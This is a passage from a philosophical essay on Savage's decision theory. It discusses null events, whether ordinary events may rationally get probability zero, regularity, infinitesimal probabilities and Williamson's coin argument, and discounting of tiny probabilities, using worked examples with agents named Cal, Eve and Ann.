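The observer can reward honest answers by honouring them only if some chance event occurs, but he also has to choose the event carefully. In the scheme where the hot man ranks three options and gets the better of two drawn at random, Savage noted that the method could fail if the man regarded one of the draws as virtually impossible. Suppose the dealer asks Cal whether she would like death or ice cream, and promises to honour her answer if the coin lands tails. She is sure it won't, so she may say anything. If she says "death", she will look just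 like Dee, and so might Eve. The dealer should instead promise to honour the answer if the coin lands heads.

### Why Cal and Eve always choose alike

Let u be Ann's utility function, and let c be the utility that everything has for Eve if the coin lands tails. For any act f:

Cal's expected utility = u(outcome of f if heads)

Eve's expected utility = 1/2 × u(outcome of f if heads) + 1/2 × c

Eve's figure is always half of Cal's plus a fixed amount, so Cal and Eve rank all nine acts, which come from three possible outcomes on each side of the coin, in the same order. They would still agree if the dealer added other prizes or lotteries, as long as Eve didn't care what she got after tails.

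They would also agree if Eve were 99% sure of tails. If her probability for tails is t, her expected utility is (1 − t) × u(outcome if heads) + t × c, which gives the same ranking for every t below 1. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) gives a similar example, in which one state can have any probability from zero up to, but not including, one.

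Rescaling cannot make Cal's zero probability for tails positive. We can turn Cal into Eve by making all outcomes equally good after tails. We can then give tails any probability below 1, provided that the probabilities of non-null events keep their ratios to one another. Baccelli therefore thinks that the usual uniqueness claim for Savage's theorem needs correcting even if we ignore rescaling. An agent's choices could determine at most those ratios, and the probability of a null event would be arbitrary.

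Eve's preferences don't violate any of Savage's axioms, if we treat the coin as part of a larger set of states. One axiom requires her to rank outcomes the same way in every event except null events, and tails is null for her. She would violate this axiom if, after tails, she no longer cared about ice cream but still minded dying. Tails then wouldn't be null, so she would have to prefer ice cream to nothing there as well.

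Adding an axiom that requires everyone to care about something in every possible event would exclude Eve. It would also exclude Cal, since the axiom would be about preferences and hers are the same as Eve's. Baccelli points out that nobody could satisfy both this requirement and Savage's axioms, which imply that each single state is null.

The observer might instead wait for the toss and then let each woman choose between ice cream and death. Savage analyses such cases as a choice made in advance between plans. There are four plans, one for each combination of choices after heads and tails. Cal and Eve both think that the two plans with ice cream after heads are equally good and better than the others. If the dealer added a cent, payable only after heads, to the plan with ice cream after heads and death after tails, either of them would choose that plan.

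If the coin did land tails and he let them choose again, they might behave differently from each other. Eve still wouldn't care, while Cal would be astonished and probably ask for ice cream. But this choice would come from a new ranking of acts, and the observer can't work out that ranking from Cal's old probabilities, because updating them on tails means dividing by zero. He would have to assume that her desires hadn't changed along with her beliefs.

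### Not caring what happens after death

An agent's own death can easily produce indifference similar to Eve's. Pawitan and Lee (2021) say in *On rereading Savage* that if someone doesn't care what happens to her wealth after she dies, all life-threatening events are null for her. Strictly speaking, this is true only of events in which she does die. A heart attack that kills one patient in ten wouldn't be null, because she would want her money if she survived.

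Eva comes closer to this case the less she cares about her heirs. Suppose she still gives dying a probability of 1/2, and a dollar for her heirs is worth k times as much to her as a dollar for herself. An observer who assumes she values both equally will infer a probability of k/(1 + k). This is 1/11 if k is 0.1, 1/101 if k is 0.01 and 1/1,001 if k is 0.001. If k is 0, he infers zero and can no longer tell her from someone who is certain she will live.

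A person may not care about money after her death and still care whether she dies. Suppose a traveller turns down free insurance, which would pay her heirs if she died in a plane crash, to avoid filling in a form. She may be certain that the plane won't crash, or she may have nobody to leave the money to. We can't tell which by changing the size of the payment, but we might by offering her a seat on a train. If she pays extra for the train because it is safer, she must think the plane could crash. Karni and Schmeidler mention a similar traveller, who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land, to show that people do choose between different chances of dying.

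The crash was null only as long as the outcomes available after it were sums of money for her heirs. Savage thought that complete indifference was easiest to imagine if we restricted the outcomes. So an observer who finds a null event should try adding outcomes. If the agent cares about any of the new ones in that event, she must give the event a positive probability. This won't help with Eve, who doesn't even care whether she lives if the coin lands tails.

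Mistaking a person's indifference to bets on an event for certainty that it won't happen can be worse than misjudging the odds. Baccelli imagines someone who consults a local expert about an election in a remote country. The expert believes that one candidate will win, but she thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no payment would matter to her afterwards. A client who inferred the candidate's chances from her bets would conclude that he had none, even though she expects him to win.

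### Listing the comparisons

Before attributing someone's choice to a bizarre desire or belief, an observer should list the explanations that fit the choice. For each pair, he should then look for a comparison about which the two make different predictions, and say so if there isn't one. In the coin case, there are at least two explanations to consider besides those of Cal, Dee and Eve.

Someone with Ann's utilities might think tails extremely unlikely without ruling it out. She would take the original gamble at any probability of tails below 1 in 100,000. To test whether she rules tails out, the dealer could offer her a choice between ice cream for certain and a gamble that yields ice cream and a small bonus if heads and death if tails. If the bonus adds b to the utility of ice cream, she takes the gamble when (1 − t) × (1 + b) is greater than 1, that is, when t is less than b/(1 + b). If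 she accepts with a bonus worth 0.000001, she must think tails has less than about a one-in-a-million chance. The dealer can lower this limit with smaller bonuses, but no finite number of such offers would establish that her probability is exactly zero.

She might also never have thought of tails. In Schipper's (2011) *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, an agent is unaware of an event if and only if her choices show that both the event and its negation are null. This can't happen in Savage's theory, because an agent for whom both were null would be indifferent between all acts, which his axioms rule out. Cal and Eve don't fit Schipper's description, because both care what they get if the coin lands heads. The test is hard to carry out, since offering someone a bet on tails makes her aware of tails.

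Comparisons between acts can't distinguish Cal from Eve. They show only that each person either gives tails no chance or doesn't care what they would get if it happened. The observer could look for other evidence, such as whether Cal has examined the coin and found heads on both sides. Baccelli shows that imaginary lotteries, one of the methods for separating belief from desire, can distinguish the two kinds of null event. In his later paper, he sets null events aside because the methods he examines there, which rely on choices alone, make no significant progress with them.

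## Deciding whether ordinary events may have probability zero

Cal accepts a gamble that will kill her if a coin lands tails, because she gives tails a probability of zero. She satisfies all of Savage's axioms, so anyone who thinks she is making a mistake needs a further requirement on belief. The usual candidate is regularity, which Hájek states in *Staying Regular?* as the rule that anything possible has a probability above zero.

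Philosophers disagree about what "possible" means here. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, takes it to mean possible as far as the agent is concerned, so an agent may give probability zero only to what she has completely ruled out. Others mean logical or metaphysical possibility. Suppose Cal gives tails probability zero because she has examined the coin, found heads on both sides and ruled out tails. She satisfies Easwaran's version but not the logical one. She would violate both if she gave tails zero while admitting that the coin might land tails.

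The logical version of the requirement would forbid Cal to be certain even of what she has just seen. David Lewis avoided this by applying the requirement only to the probabilities an agent would have before getting any evidence about the world. Cal could then assign an event probability zero, but only after learning something.

### Why zeros seem unreasonable

The best-known argument for regularity concerns learning. When an agent learns B, the standard rule, called conditioning, says that her new probability for A should be

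P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The probability of A given B is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of B. "A and B" can't be more probable than A, so if A has probability zero, it still has probability zero after you learn B.

Suppose the coin has landed out of sight, and independent witnesses report that it landed tails. Each is 100 times as likely to say this if it's true as if it's false. Someone who started with a probability of one in a million for tails would think tails about as likely as heads after three reports, and would be 99% sure of tails after four. Cal would still give tails probability zero after a thousand reports. Lewis wrote in 1980 that such a person would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Brian Skyrms made the same argument that year.

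Lewis also wanted agents to be able to learn anything possible. If Cal sees the coin land tails, updating by the rule would require dividing by zero, so the rule doesn't determine what she should believe next.

A third argument uses bets. John Kemeny and Abner Shimony both discussed it in 1955, under the name "strict coherence". If Cal gives tails a probability of zero, her fair price for a ticket that pays $1 on tails is $0, so she should be willing to give such tickets away. She might lose a dollar on each one and can't gain anything. Similarly, she is indifferent between ice cream for certain and the dealer's gamble, although the gamble is never better and might be much worse.

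Ordinary coherence only requires Cal to avoid combinations of bets that are certain to lose. Strict coherence also forbids bets that might lose and can't win. This seems reasonable for anyone who thinks tails is possible, but it would not persuade Cal if she has ruled tails out, since she would see no possible loss.

Another, simpler motivation for regularity is the idea that zero should mean "impossible". If Cal gives probability zero to both tails and a contradiction, her probabilities represent her as equally confident that each is false, even though she may think that tails could happen and the contradiction couldn't be true.

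### Easwaran's replies

Easwaran rejects all four arguments. He suggests treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by the fraction above. Karl Popper proposed a system of this kind, in which P(A given B) can have a definite value even when P(B) is zero. Cal could then have a full set of opinions about what would be true if the coin landed tails, and use them if it did.

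This solves the problem about learning that tails came up, but not the problem about the witnesses. Even in Popper's system, only evidence that had probability zero can raise a probability of zero. Easwaran replies to defenders of regularity that if people can learn propositions with probability zero, Cal can raise her probability above zero by learning one. If they can't, he doesn't think it stubborn to keep giving such propositions a low probability.

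The reply works for the cases Easwaran has in mind, such as a dart landing exactly on a line with no width, where no observation could confirm that the event happened, but it doesn't work for a coin. Cal knows that witnesses sometimes say "tails", if only by mistake, so their reports have a positive probability for her. These reports are ordinary evidence for tails, but she can't count them as such. So the argument from stubbornness remains a good objection to Cal even if it fails as an argument for regularity in general.

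Easwaran suggests a tie-breaker for these bets. An agent who assigns tails probability zero may compare acts by expected utility and, when two acts tie, reject one that could turn out worse than the other but not better. She would then prefer ice cream for certain to the gamble.

That policy is coherent, but it violates Savage's continuity axiom. The axiom requires that we can divide the states into finitely many events so that she would still prefer the certain ice cream if we replaced it with death in any one event. But at least one of those events must have positive probability, and if we put death there, the gamble has the higher expected utility and her preference reverses. Like the lexical Ann, who would accept no extra risk of death for ice cream, she uses a lesser consideration only to break ties. Cal herself is indifferent, so she cannot use this defence.

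Easwaran replies to the thought about meaning that a probability is only part of how we represent someone's beliefs. We also list the possibilities she recognizes. Tails can be on that list when a contradiction isn't, even if both have probability zero.

### Possibilities too small for ordinary numbers

Savage's theory conflicts with regularity if regularity covers every possibility. Suppose Ann thinks a single state s is more likely than an impossible event. She will then prefer an act that yields ice cream in s and death in every other state to an act that yields death in every state. By continuity, we can divide the states into finitely many events so that she keeps this preference if we change the second act to yield ice cream on any one of them. If we make the change on the event that contains s, the second act yields ice cream in s and perhaps in other states, so it is at least as good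 as the first. Ann then can't still prefer the first act, so s must have probability zero.

Savage's theory requires states, which are complete descriptions of the world, to have probability zero. Rain need not have probability zero, because it is an event containing infinitely many states, which differ in other ways, such as how a long series of coin tosses turns out. The theory leaves the probability of rain to the agent.

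Other examples don't depend on Savage's axioms. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, and consider the vertical line through the centre. The dart has a 1/100 chance of landing in a strip around that line one hundredth as wide as the board, and a 1/1,000,000 chance of landing in a strip one millionth as wide. The line lies inside every such strip, so its probability is smaller than every positive ordinary number. Yet the dart's centre has to land on some vertical line. Easwaran's more realistic example is the exact value of a physical constant, which experiments can only narrow to a range.

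We can't avoid zero probabilities by dropping the assumption that all the lines are equally likely. At most one line can have a probability above 1/2, at most two above 1/3, at most three above 1/4, and so on, or the probabilities would add up to more than 1. We could therefore list all the lines with positive probability. Georg Cantor proved that the points along a line are too many to list, so most of the lines on the board must have probability zero.

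Hájek proves a general result of this kind, the Four Horn theorem, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*. According to the theorem, every probability assignment has uncountably many trouble spots, which are genuine possibilities whose probability is zero, infinitesimal, vague or undefined.

### Infinitely many heads

An infinitesimal is a number greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. In the 1960s, Abraham Robinson showed that such numbers can obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, in systems called the hyperreals. Lewis and Skyrms proposed using them for cases like the dart.

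In 2007, the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that infinitesimal probabilities don't help us avoid giving some possible events probability zero. In his example, someone tosses a fair coin once a second for ever. The probability that every toss lands heads is x, and the probability that every toss after the first lands heads is y.

1. For every toss to land heads, the first must land heads, which has a probability of 1/2, and so must all the others. The tosses are independent, so x = y/2.
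2. The tosses after the first are themselves an endless series of fair tosses, which merely starts a second later. The starting time shouldn't matter, so y = x.
3. Therefore x = x/2, and x = 0.

The last step is also valid for infinitesimals, because they obey the same algebra. If the argument works, an endless run of heads has probability zero whatever kind of numbers we use.

Step 2 is the disputed step. Williamson supports it by imagining a second fair coin, whose tosses begin at the time of the first coin's second toss. The second coin seems exactly as likely as the first to land heads for ever, because only the starting time differs. It also seems exactly as likely to land heads for ever as the first coin is to land heads on every toss from its second onwards, because those tosses happen at the same times.

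Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, denies that the two events in the argument have the same structure (are isomorphic). Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, object that Williamson already chooses a mathematical model by numbering the tosses 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. We could instead represent a vast number of tosses by a set that has an infinitely large number of members but behaves like a finite one. Dropping a toss makes such a set smaller, so the series that starts later no longer matches the original.

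This is a fair warning against drawing conclusions about physical coins from one piece of mathematics. But Williamson can stipulate one toss for each ordinary whole number. If Ann thinks such a series is possible, she needs a probability that every toss in it lands heads, and a model of a different series doesn't provide one.

### A probability theory with infinitesimals

*Infinitesimal Probabilities* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers 2018) defends a theory that gives every possible event a positive probability. The theory also gives every set of outcomes a probability, lets us add up the probabilities of any collection of incompatible events, and allows fair lotteries of any size.

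In their theory, each ticket in a fair lottery numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on has probability 1/α, where α is an infinitely large number that measures how many tickets there are. This avoids some problems with giving each ticket probability zero. If Ann learns that the winner is ticket 1, 2 or 3, her probability for ticket 1 should be one third. The theory gives (1/α)/(3/α) = 1/3, whereas probabilities of zero would give 0/0, which is undefined. Ann can also prefer having a ticket to not having one, because its expected utility is infinitesimal instead of zero.

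Their reply to Williamson is easiest to follow using a lottery with infinitely many tickets. Suppose each ticket has probability x of winning, and someone removes a losing ticket before the draw. Each remaining ticket's probability should rise slightly, to x/(1 − x). But we could renumber the remaining tickets 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the lottery would look just as it did before. If each ticket therefore still has probability x, then x = x/(1 − x), which is true only if x is zero.

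Benci and colleagues answer that renumbering the tickets changes the model. If we keep the original model, each ticket has probability 1/α before the removal and 1/(α − 1) afterwards. If we make a new model for the remaining tickets, each has probability 1/α, but we can't equate probabilities from the two models. Similarly, Williamson counts tosses from the first toss in one equation and from the second in the other.

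The reply shows that infinitesimal probabilities are consistent. But suppose Ann can bet on either of Williamson's two coins, so she needs a single model for both. The first coin is twice as likely to land all heads from its second toss onwards as from its first. The probability that the second coin lands all heads can't equal both of these probabilities. Ann must therefore treat the second coin differently either from the first coin, because of when it starts, or from a coin tossed at exactly the same moments. Easwaran doesn't require numbers to settle every comparison, so he can say instead that all heads on the second coin is neither more nor less likely than either run of heads on the first.

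### How small is an infinitesimal chance?

Easwaran also argues that every infinitesimal is too small to be the probability of an endless run of heads. For any infinitesimal e, Robinson's systems contain an infinitely large number N for which 1/2^N is greater than e. If the coin were tossed N times, the chance that every toss landed heads would seem to be 1/2^N. Those N tosses would include every ordinary toss, so heads on every ordinary toss must be at least as likely as heads on all N. Its probability is therefore greater than e.

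In *Why infinitesimals are too small to help with infinite lotteries*, Pruss (2012) compares giving each ticket in an infinite lottery an infinitesimal chance of winning to giving each ticket in a three-ticket lottery a 1/100 chance. That chance is plainly too small, because the sensible value is 1/3. In a later argument, which Benci and colleagues discuss, Pruss supposes that each ticket in the infinite lottery has an infinitesimal probability e. He then considers a larger lottery with M tickets, where M is infinite but much smaller than 1/e. Each of these tickets should have a probability of 1/M, which is greater than e. But the M tickets include all those in the first lottery, so a ticket would have a better chance in the larger lottery than in the smaller one.

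Benci and colleagues reply that both arguments combine probabilities from different theories. The theory that gives 1/2^N and 1/M assigns no probability to the set of all ordinary tosses or tickets. Their own theory covers both lotteries and gives each ticket in the larger one a probability below 1/M. This reply removes the contradiction, but we can now learn little from an infinitesimal probability until we know which theory it comes from.

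Easwaran's other objection is that no physical facts about Ann could give her an infinitesimal degree of belief in an ordinary proposition. He assumes that a person's degrees of belief depend on physical facts, that ordinary real numbers can describe all those facts, and that the dependence isn't extraordinarily complicated. An infinitesimal degree of belief would then require a function from real numbers to infinitesimals, and standard set theory can't prove that one exists without the axiom of choice. He admits that the assumptions about physics and the mind are controversial, but he doesn't think we should reject them just to save regularity.

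It may also be hard to say which infinitesimal she should use. According to Bottazzi and Katz, Pruss argues that we can always rescale the infinitesimal parts of an agent's probabilities without changing which choices maximize her expected utility. For instance, doubling them would turn 1/2 + e into 1/2 + 2e, and e into 2e. Bottazzi and Katz reply that the rescaled functions lie outside the part of the hyperreal system to which its main methods apply. But they also show that the usual assumptions about a fair spinner don't determine a unique model, with or without infinitesimals. Benci and colleagues accept that many of their functions can describe the same lottery equally well.

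None of this would help much with Cal. Suppose she obeyed regularity by giving tails an infinitesimal probability. She would prefer ice cream for certain to ice cream on heads and death on tails. But if we added a cent to the prize for heads, she would take the gamble, because a cent has ordinary positive value to her and the risk of death lowers the gamble's expected utility by only an infinitesimal amount. She would also be just as stubborn about the witnesses. Four reports would multiply the odds of tails by 100 million, but an infinitesimal multiplied by 100 million is still infinitesimal.

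So regularity is too strong as a criticism of Cal, because it also rules out harmless zeros for exact points on a dartboard, and too weak, because she can satisfy it by adopting a number that changes almost nothing. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, points out that endless coin tosses and continuous spinners don't arise in scientific practice. He argues that for the cases that do arise, we can choose ordinary probabilities that preserve "enough" regularity.

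### When the chance is known

A narrower rule could apply only when Cal knows something about the coin's objective chance of landing tails. In 1980, Lewis proposed the Principal Principle, which says roughly that

P(A given that the chance of A is x) = x

If Cal is certain that the chance of tails is 1/2, she should give tails a probability of 1/2. The principle doesn't apply if she has more direct information about the result, such as having seen the coin land.

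She may be uncertain of the chance of tails. Suppose she gives a 90% probability to the coin having two heads and 10% to it being fair. Her probability for tails should then be 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05, and with Ann's utilities she should refuse the gamble. She can give tails probability zero only if she also gives probability zero to the coin being fair and to every other hypothesis on which tails has a known positive chance.

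The principle therefore forbids Cal from being certain that a coin she knows is fair won't land tails. We would need another rule, about what she may believe about chances, to forbid her from being certain for no reason that the coin has two heads.

The principle also gives little help to someone who believes the weather is already settled, so that the chance of rain tomorrow is either 0 or 1. If she is certain the chance is 0, she can give rain probability zero without violating the principle. In the dart case, the principle conflicts with regularity. If the chance of hitting an exact line is zero, someone who knows this should give hitting it probability zero too, although the dart might land there. Lewis avoided the conflict by allowing infinitesimal chances as well as infinitesimal degrees of belief.

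### When the evidence leaves it open

A broader rule would require the agent to give a positive probability to any ordinary event that their evidence doesn't exclude. This would cover rain, and also Cal's case if Cal has no evidence that the coin has two heads.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) explain in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* why we can't expect such a rule from the axioms. They compare the axioms to the moral principle that we should treat equals equally. Someone could obey that principle by being equally cruel to everyone, so it can't be the whole of morality. Savage's axioms likewise require a person's choices to be consistent with one another, but on their own they don't constrain what she believes.

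Gilboa and colleagues give the example of someone who starts with a probability of zero that smoking is dangerous. Her probability stays at zero however many medical studies she reads. She has violated no axiom, but her belief is irrational given the evidence. They therefore distinguish internal coherence, which the axioms describe, from external coherence with data and scientific reasoning. They say that, at a minimum, a rational person's beliefs must not conflict with the available data and sound reasoning from it. By this standard, the smoker's belief is irrational, and so is Cal's if she knows how ordinary coins behave.

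They also describe a higher standard, that people should hold only beliefs they can justify. This would be a problem for Savage's theory as well as for Cal. Suppose you see a poster for a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites" and have no idea what either word means. Savage's theory requires you to have a definite probability that all cydophines are abordites. Any number would be consistent, but it seems irrational to pick 72.3% and insist on it.

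The same difficulty arises in serious decisions. A health official may have to decide on a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, without knowing how many of either. Gilboa and colleagues don't think it would be rational for her to choose probabilities arbitrarily and act on them. She could instead keep to a default, which leaves some comparisons unsettled, or prepare for the worst case, which violates the sure-thing principle. They conclude that there may be no perfectly rational choice.

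Cal's critics can say that zero is the wrong probability for tails without appealing to the higher standard, because they don't have to say which number is right. If Cal has never seen the coin before and doesn't trust the dealer, she might reasonably be unable to choose between 0.1 and 0.6. The rule only requires her to give tails a probability above zero.

The rule also doesn't force anyone to use infinitesimals. We can give a positive probability to every event on a finite list, and even on an infinite list if the probabilities shrink quickly enough, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The dartboard was a problem because it had too many possible lines to list.

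It is hard to decide when evidence excludes a possibility. Suppose Cal has looked at both sides of the coin and seen two heads. The dealer might still have swapped the coin while she blinked. If every such possibility counts as open, we are back to something close to regularity for everything logically possible. If some possibilities are too far-fetched to count, we need a theory of evidence to identify them, and the axioms of decision theory don't contain one.

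A rule against zero probabilities still allows absurdly small ones. If Cal gave tails a probability of 1 in 10^100, she would satisfy the rule and accept the dealer's gamble as readily as before. She would need fifty of the earlier witnesses before she thought tails about as likely as heads. This probability is still better than zero, which no number of witnesses could change, but the main problem with her belief is that it's far too low for someone with her evidence.

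### Treating tiny probabilities as zero

Some philosophers think we can treat more events as having probability zero when we make decisions. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that a rational agent need not consider outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. In 2019, Bradley Monton argued that we should treat very small probabilities as zero however much is at stake.

One reason to assign some events probability zero is to avoid decisions that depend on remote chances of enormous rewards. Suppose a stranger offers Ann a fantastic afterlife in exchange for her ice cream. She thinks there is one chance in a trillion that he can provide it, but she values the afterlife a thousand trillion times as much as the ice cream. The offer then has an expected value a thousand times that of the ice cream, so under expected-utility theory she should accept, even though the stranger has given her no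 reason to believe him.

Savage's axioms imply that utility has an upper limit, which already rules out accepting some of these offers. If nothing could be more than a million times as valuable to Ann as her ice cream, she should refuse any offer whose chance of success is below one in a million. But the limit might be much higher, in which case the problem remains.

Cournot's principle, an older idea in probability theory, resembles Smith's and Monton's. It connects very small probabilities with practical certainty, and Andrei Kolmogorov adopted it when he set out the modern theory in 1933. As *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2026) explains, even a probability of zero implies only that an event is practically impossible on a particular, unrepeated trial. The restriction to one trial matters because a one-in-ten-million risk of a fatal crash, which a driver might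 ignore on a single trip, grows to nearly 10% over a million trips.

A lottery with ten million tickets shows why it is hard to turn this into a rule for decisions. Suppose exactly one ticket will win a billion dollars, each dollar is worth the same to Ann, and she treats any probability below one in a million as zero. Each ticket has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning, so she treats each chance as zero, although she knows that one ticket will win. She would pay nothing for one ticket, even though its expected value is $100, and nothing for nine. But if she already had nine, a tenth would raise her chance of winning to one in a million, so she would pay up to $1,000 for it.

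Petra Kosonen argues that the results of discounting also depend on how finely we divide outcomes. Suppose the dealer will kill Ann whichever ticket is drawn, but in a slightly different way for each. If we count these as ten million different outcomes, each has a negligible probability, so she ignores a certain death. We could avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all the tickets that lead to death before applying the threshold, but we would then need to know which differences between outcomes to ignore, as we did when Dora split ice cream in two.

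Kosonen's other main objection is that people who discount small probabilities violate independence and continuity, and so face money pumps. Gustafsson's scheme against people who violate independence works here too. Suppose Ann has a ticket that pays $1,000 if an event with a 1-in-20,000 chance happens. The ticket is worth five cents to her. If the event happens, a dealer will let her exchange the $1,000 for a 1-in-100 chance of a million dollars. She would accept, because that chance is worth $10,000.

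As of today, accepting the offer would leave her with a 1-in-2,000,000 chance of a million dollars, which is below her threshold, so she considers it worthless. She therefore pays the dealer a cent now not to make the offer, although she could have kept her ticket for free by refusing the offer later. Her choices conflict even though she loses only a cent.

Discounting is still different from what Cal does. A discounter who thinks tails has a one-in-ten-million chance acts as if it had none, but she keeps the real figure in mind. After one witness reports tails, her probability rises to about one in 100,000 and she stops ignoring it, whereas Cal can't recover in this way. Someone can therefore discount small probabilities when she acts without violating regularity in her beliefs.

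### Must we tolerate Cal if we tolerate Bob?

If we say Bob may prefer death to ice cream because decision theory deals only with consistency, we seem to have the same reason to let Cal give tails a probability of zero. Gilboa and colleagues note that we can ask for further constraints on tastes as well as beliefs, though they discuss only beliefs.

Decision theory treats the two cases alike. It takes Bob's utilities and Cal's probabilities as given, and implies which gamble each should choose. But someone who leaves the evaluation of Bob's preference to another subject, such as ethics, can likewise leave the evaluation of Cal's belief to the theory of knowledge, and the two judgments might differ.

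Hume held that beliefs can misrepresent the world and passions can't, which is a good reason to expect the standards for beliefs and preferences to differ. Cal can count how often ordinary coins land tails, so if she gives tails probability zero, she would have to explain why her coin is different. Bob can learn everything about ice cream and death without finding anything that conflicts with preferring death.

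Cal gives tails probability zero and Ann gives it 1/2. Even if Cal's belief isn't false either, since neither probability is an outright claim about how the coin will land, we can compare their accuracy. Suppose we penalize each person by the square of the difference between her probability for tails and the result, counting tails as 1 and heads as 0. If the coin is fair, Cal's penalty is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so it averages 0.5, while Ann's is always 0.25. We have no comparable way to score Bob's utilities, because we can't learn from the coin's behaviour how much he ought to want death.

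Even someone who judges people only by their own ends can criticize Cal. She wants ice cream and dreads death, and if the coin is fair, acting on her belief gives her an even chance of dying. Bob's preference doesn't frustrate his aims in this way, because he wants the outcome he chooses. Cal is certain of heads, so she can't see the problem herself, and the criticism depends on facts or evidence about the coin.

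A strict subjectivist may reject this and say that any consistent starting beliefs are as good as any others. She can tolerate both Cal and Bob, but she must also tolerate the smoker whom no study could persuade. Parfit's followers would criticize both Bob and Cal. People who accept Hume's contrast can consistently tolerate Bob and criticize Cal, and the axioms alone don't rule this out.

But they can't base this criticism on her choices between acts, because Eve makes the same choices while thinking the coin is fair. Eve breaks no rule about evidence, and anyone who objects to her indifference is objecting to a desire.
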